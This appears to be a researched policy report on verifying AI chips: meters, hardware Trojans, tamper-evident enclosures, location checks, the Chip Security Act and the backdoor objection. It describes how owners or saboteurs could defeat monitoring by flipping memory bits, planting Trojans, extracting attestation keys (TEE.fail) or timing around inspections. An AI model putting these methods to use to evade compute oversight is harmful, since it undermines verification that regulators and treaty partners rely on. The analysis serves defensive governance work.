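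Engineers can guard against this by storing several copies of the count, adding error-correcting codes that detect and repair small numbers of flips, or comparing the count with another measurement, such as energy use. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting the memory inside a secure enclosure, filtering its power supply and adding circuits that detect attempts to cause faults. A meter needs only a few bytes, so this protection would take far fewer resources than protecting an entire language model.

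*AttentionBreaker* is closer to data-centre AI than the counter study is, because it used a real language model and data-centre chips. However, the experiments flipped the chosen bits in software, so they show the effect of the flips but not whether an attacker could cause them in the memory of a working AI chip, where error correction might undo them. This attack would suit a saboteur, since a developer has no reason to ruin their own model, whereas the person with a motive to change a meter is the chip's owner, who has physical access and plenty of time.

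### Trojans and design flaws

A chip can also give false reports because someone built it to. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a chip's design or manufacture. It may do nothing until a rare event triggers it, which makes it hard to find by ordinary testing. If a Trojan were triggered by one particular 64-bit number, testers trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find it.

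Rival states would have reason to suspect each other of this. A state that bought chips from its rival might fear a Trojan that could disable them in a crisis or leak secrets. The state whose companies designed the chips might fear that the buyer had altered them to report less work than they did. Basu's studies address several points at which someone could make such a change or an inspector could look for one.

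Engineers first write a chip's design as code. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates and then into a layout, which specifies where the factory must put every transistor and wire. *CAD-Base* (2019), which RPI lists as the work of Basu and six colleagues, examines this software as a route for attacks on the electronics supply chain. If an attacker altered the software, honest engineers could write a sound design and still send a malicious layout to the factory. A foreign inspector who read every line of the engineers' code would miss the change. The inspector could compare the layout with the code, but that comparison also requires software, so each state would probably want to use its own.

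*A Needle in the Haystack* (2024), by Xingyu Meng, Abhrajit Sengupta and Basu, concerns the next stage, inspecting a circuit's layout for Trojans. This inspection could catch changes made by the design software. But the chip company would have to show a rival state one of its most valuable secrets, since a layout reveals a great deal about how to copy a chip. The inspector would still have to establish that the factory had followed the layout.

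Accidental flaws can be as damaging as Trojans. If a design mistake let ordinary programs write to a secure meter, the owner could falsify the count without opening the chip. *SymbFuzz* (2025), by Samit Miftah, Basu and three others, combines two methods of finding bugs before manufacture. Fuzzing tests a design with many automatically generated inputs to find faulty behaviour. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra, and calculates which values would lead to a given point in the design. In principle, it could work out the 64-bit number in the earlier example from the circuit that checks for it, which might take seconds instead of centuries.

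Symbolic execution scales poorly because the number of possible paths can double with each decision the circuit makes. Forty independent decisions give about a trillion paths. Researchers therefore use fuzzing to explore most of the design quickly and save symbolic execution for places that random inputs rarely reach. The combination can find many bugs, but failing to find one in a large design does not prove there are none.

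Basu has also worked on detecting Trojans in finished chips, by running them faster than normal or deliberately aging their circuits. An advantage of such tests is that inspectors can apply them to the actual hardware. Alternatively, inspectors could take apart a random sample of chips. If 1% of the chips contained a Trojan, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But the inspectors would have to recognise the Trojan, and if a state altered only ten chips in 100,000, there would be a 97% chance that the sample included none of them.

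The hardware in Basu's studies differs from a data-centre AI chip mainly in scale. The studies cover circuits and systems-on-chip, which combine a processor and other components on one piece of silicon. They do not show that the methods work on a processor with tens of billions of transistors. The most advanced AI chips also join several pieces of silicon in one package, which adds connections to inspect. O'Gara and colleagues note that this complexity makes it harder for attackers to locate and alter a particular security feature, but also harder for defenders to discover a Trojan.

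Basu's methods seem better suited to the small security module that signs the reports. O'Gara and colleagues think the module's simplicity makes it more practical to verify formally, that is, to prove mathematically that the design has certain properties, such as resistance to a known class of attack. Basu's laboratory has also developed *SCAR* (2024), a tool that analyses designs for side channels in their power use that could reveal a key. Rival states might be able to check a module of this size together, but they would also have to check the meter that supplies its data and the connection between the two. They would also need to watch the module being made or find a manufacturer they both trusted, because checking a design cannot show what the factory actually made.

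## What chips already in use show about feasibility and tamper resistance

Even a chip that leaves the factory free of Trojans and design flaws will spend years with an owner who may want to alter it. Ordinary chip security is usually meant to protect users, for example by stopping thieves from copying their data, so it does not treat the owner as a possible attacker. O'Gara and colleagues judge that today's trusted execution environments are not physically secure enough to withstand an untrusted operator at a site that nobody inspects.

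### How determined the owner is

The paper describes three settings from an earlier report by Aarne and colleagues. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend substantial sums but still do not want to be caught. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very heavily and do not care who finds out.

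Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, uses the same three settings in its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* to decide where the technology is worth funding. Longview thinks outsiders can check minimal adversaries, such as typical private companies, without special hardware, and that probably no one can stop open adversaries, such as rival states, from tampering successfully. This leaves covert adversaries as the main target, such as a state that has signed a treaty and wants the other side to stay in it. If that state stopped caring about the treaty, the chips could at best give the other side some warning.

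O'Gara and colleagues also distinguish between kinds of protection:

| Term | What the protection does |
|---|---|
| Tamper-proof | Makes tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given their skills and budgets |
| Tamper-resistant | Makes tampering too costly for some attackers, but not for all relevant ones |
| Tamper-evident | Does not prevent tampering, but lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that it has happened |
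| Tamper-respondent | Reacts when it detects tampering, for example by deleting keys |

Tamper-evident seals can deter a covert attacker if inspectors check them, but they will not deter someone who tampers openly. How well inspections work also depends on how many chips the owner has to alter. To hide half of a training run by making meters read zero, the owner of 100,000 chips would have to alter about 50,000 of them. A random sample of ten chips would then have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of including at least one altered chip. Linking two clusters meant to be separate might require altering only a few devices, which a small sample would almost certainly miss.

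### Protecting a chip from its owner

The main defence discussed is an intrusion-detecting enclosure around a single chip, a server or a whole rack. One design uses a fine electrical mesh whose properties change if someone cuts or moves it. Another broadcasts radio waves inside the enclosure and measures how they reflect, since an opening would probably change the pattern. If the device detects a breach, it can erase the keys that the chip needs to start up or sign reports. Some commercial security modules from IBM already erase keys this way. More drastic responses would permanently disable the chip.

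Sensors need electricity, so an attacker might open the enclosure while the power is off or the chip is in transit. One solution is to put batteries inside. Another is to derive a key from the enclosure itself, as in a design that Vincent Immler, one of the ten authors, published with colleagues in 2018. It relies on small manufacturing variations that make every enclosure slightly different:

1. The device measures the electrical properties of its enclosure and calculates a key from them. It uses this key to encrypt its secrets and does not store the key.
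2. Each time the device is switched on, it measures the enclosure again and recalculates the key.
3. If someone has damaged the enclosure in the meantime, the measurements differ, the calculation produces the wrong key, and the secrets stay unreadable.
4. While the device is running, the same circuits watch for intrusion and delete the key if they detect any.

The difficulty is that the calculation must tolerate small changes caused by temperature and age without also tolerating a small hole.

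The authors recommend layering several defences that can trigger one another, so that an attacker cannot study each one separately. If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. A shared weakness, such as a common power supply, would remove much of this benefit. The authors also estimate that AI chips last around three years, which they expect to limit the damage from a successful attack if designers fix the weakness in the next generation. However, some of the laboratory equipment that attackers use to examine and alter chips is getting cheaper.

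Most research on protecting hardware from tampering concerns smart cards and other small, low-power devices. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and any vent or pipe that carries the heat away also gives an attacker a possible way in. Staff would also have to open enclosures to replace failed chips, about 14 a day in a 100,000-chip cluster if 5% failed each year. Either an inspector would have to attend each repair, or the owner would have a legitimate reason to open enclosures unsupervised every day. A rack-sized enclosure would also protect the connections between the chips inside it, but staff would have to open it whenever any of those chips failed.

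Designing new chips with better protection would avoid some of these problems, but O'Gara and colleagues consider it less promising because of the delay. They cite one count that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre chips in 2023, and a new design would not protect those. They therefore especially value firmware changes and enclosures that fit existing chips. They think it plausible that the extra features would add only a small percentage to the price of an AI chip, but they give no figures.

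Firmware updates are quick to deploy but provide weaker security, because they cannot repair physical weaknesses in the chips they run on. A secure meter added by an update is only as trustworthy as the circuits that check the firmware and store the keys.

### Attacks on commercial hardware

The most relevant test of those circuits is TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed in 2025. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers used physical access to a server to extract keys from the trusted execution environments of Intel and AMD processors, and attackers could also use such keys to defeat Nvidia's protections for AI workloads. A remote verifier would then receive a valid report that the work was running in a protected area when it was not.

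TEE.fail matters most in the covertly adversarial setting because the equipment is cheap and the forged reports look genuine to a remote verifier. A company in the minimally adversarial setting could also afford the attack, but its own staff might expose it. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations. Both companies treat such physical attacks as outside the features' scope, a gap O'Gara and colleagues had warned about a few months earlier.

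Attestation could still be workable despite this result. The extracted keys came from servers' main processors, whose memory sits in separate modules. High-end AI chips usually have their memory in the same package, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach. A sensing enclosure around the server might also have exposed the attack. Until AI chips can perform attestation on their own, however, checks that depend on the main processor share its weaknesses. Longview Philanthropy notes that an early prototype for locating AI chips relies on the main processor being trustworthy, and it lists removing that assumption as a task for further research.

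*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto, showed that a program running on an Nvidia A6000, a workstation graphics processor, could flip bits in the chip's memory. Basu's *AttentionBreaker* study flipped bits only in software. The result matters even in the minimally adversarial setting, because the attacker could be another customer sharing the chip rather than its owner. Error correction is the main countermeasure, but an A6000's owner can turn it off, so in the covert and open settings a verifier would want signed reports of whether it was on. The A6000 uses a different type of memory from the H100, so the result may not apply to the largest clusters.

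Owners have also altered hardware for profit. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. These reports suggest that physical modification can be practical on an industrial scale, at least where the hardware has little protection against it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that components could check one another's identities and not operate in new combinations.

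Commercial limits on what chips can do have a mixed record. Intel sells licences that unlock extra functions in some of its server processors, which the paper cites as a precedent for its own licensing proposal. Longview's examples include Nvidia's restriction on cryptocurrency mining with some of its gaming chips. By 2022, mining software could get around that restriction, and the people who defeated it had far fewer resources than a state.

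Chipmakers are starting to add more physical protection. Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reported in November that AMD was building "backside protection" into its silicon. Attackers can find the back of a chip easier to target because wiring covers the circuits from the front. The announcement appears to concern AMD's Versal Gen 2 chips, which contain circuits that customers can reconfigure, rather than its data-centre AI chips. The protection may still help research on AI chips, because O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing protections on reconfigurable chips when the designers of AI chips will not cooperate.

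### Location software and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest of the four mechanisms to wide adoption, because smuggling gives the US government an immediate use for them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

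Nvidia already has some of the necessary technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia can estimate a chip's location from the delay in messages between the chip and the company's servers, the same principle that O'Gara and colleagues propose. Nvidia has not said whether the software could prevent smuggling. A tool for customers probably could not do so by itself, since smugglers have no reason to use it.

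The US Chip Security Act would require some form of checking for exported AI chips, but its supporters and the industry disagree about whether this is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster has an interest in the bill and had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But independent experts also told Reuters in 2025 that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in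 Nvidia's chips.

Both sides could be partly right. Estimating the location of an honest customer's chip is feasible now. Showing that the estimate is reliable when the owner has extracted the chip's key is much harder, and nobody appears to have done it on a large scale.

The bill is compatible with either view because it would let the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies, and a signal that a chip sends when it comes online. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 would require the department to impose a method within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques that are feasible when it is enacted. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the schedule could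 move chips before the inspectors arrived. The same concern applies to tamper-evident seals, which work much better when owners cannot predict who will check them and when.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Senator Banks's office, July 2026) said that an amendment would add the act to the Senate's annual defence bill. By October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). In mid-November, the act was still under negotiation as part of that legislation, and observers expected a final text in December.

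The act covers only location. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. In 2025, Reuters described a similar plan to stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. Such a law would bring the paper's licensing mechanism into use, but licensing has so far made less progress in Congress than location checks.

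Philanthropists are paying for some of the engineering. Longview's call, which closed in June 2025, offered an expected $2 million to $10 million for prototypes, enclosures that fit existing Nvidia chips, and teams that would try to break both. By comparison, the largest AI data centres cost billions of dollars. Longview asked for mechanisms that could be in use within one to five years, and for location checks accurate to about 100 to 500 km. Light in a vacuum travels 100 km and back in just under 0.7 milliseconds, so a server can prove that a chip is within 100 km only if the chip's reply arrives within that time. The time the chip takes to produce its signature counts towards the limit, so the design of the security module affects the precision of the location check.

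### The backdoor objection

The main objection to hardware-enabled mechanisms is that they are backdoors. A function that reports to a regulator could also help someone spy on the chip's owner, and one that limits the chip could help someone sabotage it. O'Gara and colleagues themselves raise the precedent of the Clipper chip, which threatened the privacy of phone calls. But a licensing system for AI chips could let whoever controlled the licences shut down another country's data centres.

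Nvidia has to answer this suspicion in China while US lawmakers press it to do more tracking. Tom's Hardware reports that the company has denied Chinese claims that its chips contain kill switches or active tracking hardware, and that it opposes compulsory tracking. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with the denial because it uses software, not a hidden circuit, to estimate location from network delays. But if the United States made location reports compulsory, foreign buyers would have more reason to worry about what else the chips could do.

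O'Gara and colleagues accept much of the objection. They say that a government agency with access to information about AI chips could use it for surveillance, and that the agency would attract hackers even if it never abused its position. Developers who fear leaks could also rush to stay ahead of rivals who might learn their secrets. But they note that authoritarian governments already have other tools, such as facial recognition and internet censorship, so it is unclear how much these mechanisms would add. Facial recognition cannot switch off a foreign data centre, so this argument applies better to surveillance than to sabotage.

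The authors' first safeguard is to monitor only high-performance systems that could contribute to catastrophes or threaten national security, and they suggest exempting gaming chips. US lawmakers may choose a broader scope. Before the committee vote in March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the Chip Security Act would also cover high-end gaming chips. The factories that convert gaming cards for AI work help explain why lawmakers might want this, and they make an exemption harder to defend.

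The authors would also like chips to disclose information only with the owner's knowledge and consent. Fleet Intelligence comes closest to this in practice, because customers use it to monitor their own chips. Consent-based disclosure works well for companies that want to prove they have obeyed a rule, but it can catch violators only if regulators treat a refusal to report as grounds for an inspection or for withholding future chips.

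Alternatively, chips could enforce agreed rules themselves and report nothing. Intel's licences and Nvidia's mining restriction show that companies can sell chips with built-in limits, but in both cases the manufacturer chose the rule for commercial reasons. Local enforcement protects privacy better than reporting, but it increases the fear of sabotage because a mistaken or malicious rule would take effect immediately.

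The authors would publish the mechanisms' design so that owners could check what information leaves the chip, but keep the rest of the chip's design secret to protect the manufacturer. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia have supported a similar approach for a related component through Caliptra, an open design for a small security module in data-centre chips. However, people cannot confirm what the factory made by reading the design.

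The paper's strongest proposed protection against sabotage is to have chips reject any change to the mechanisms unless several international parties have approved it. No commercial AI chip appears to work this way. Manufacturers normally sign firmware updates alone, so a government with legal power over a manufacturer might be able to force it to change the rules in chips that customers abroad already own. Requiring several signatures would prevent this, but it could delay urgent security fixes if one party refused to sign.
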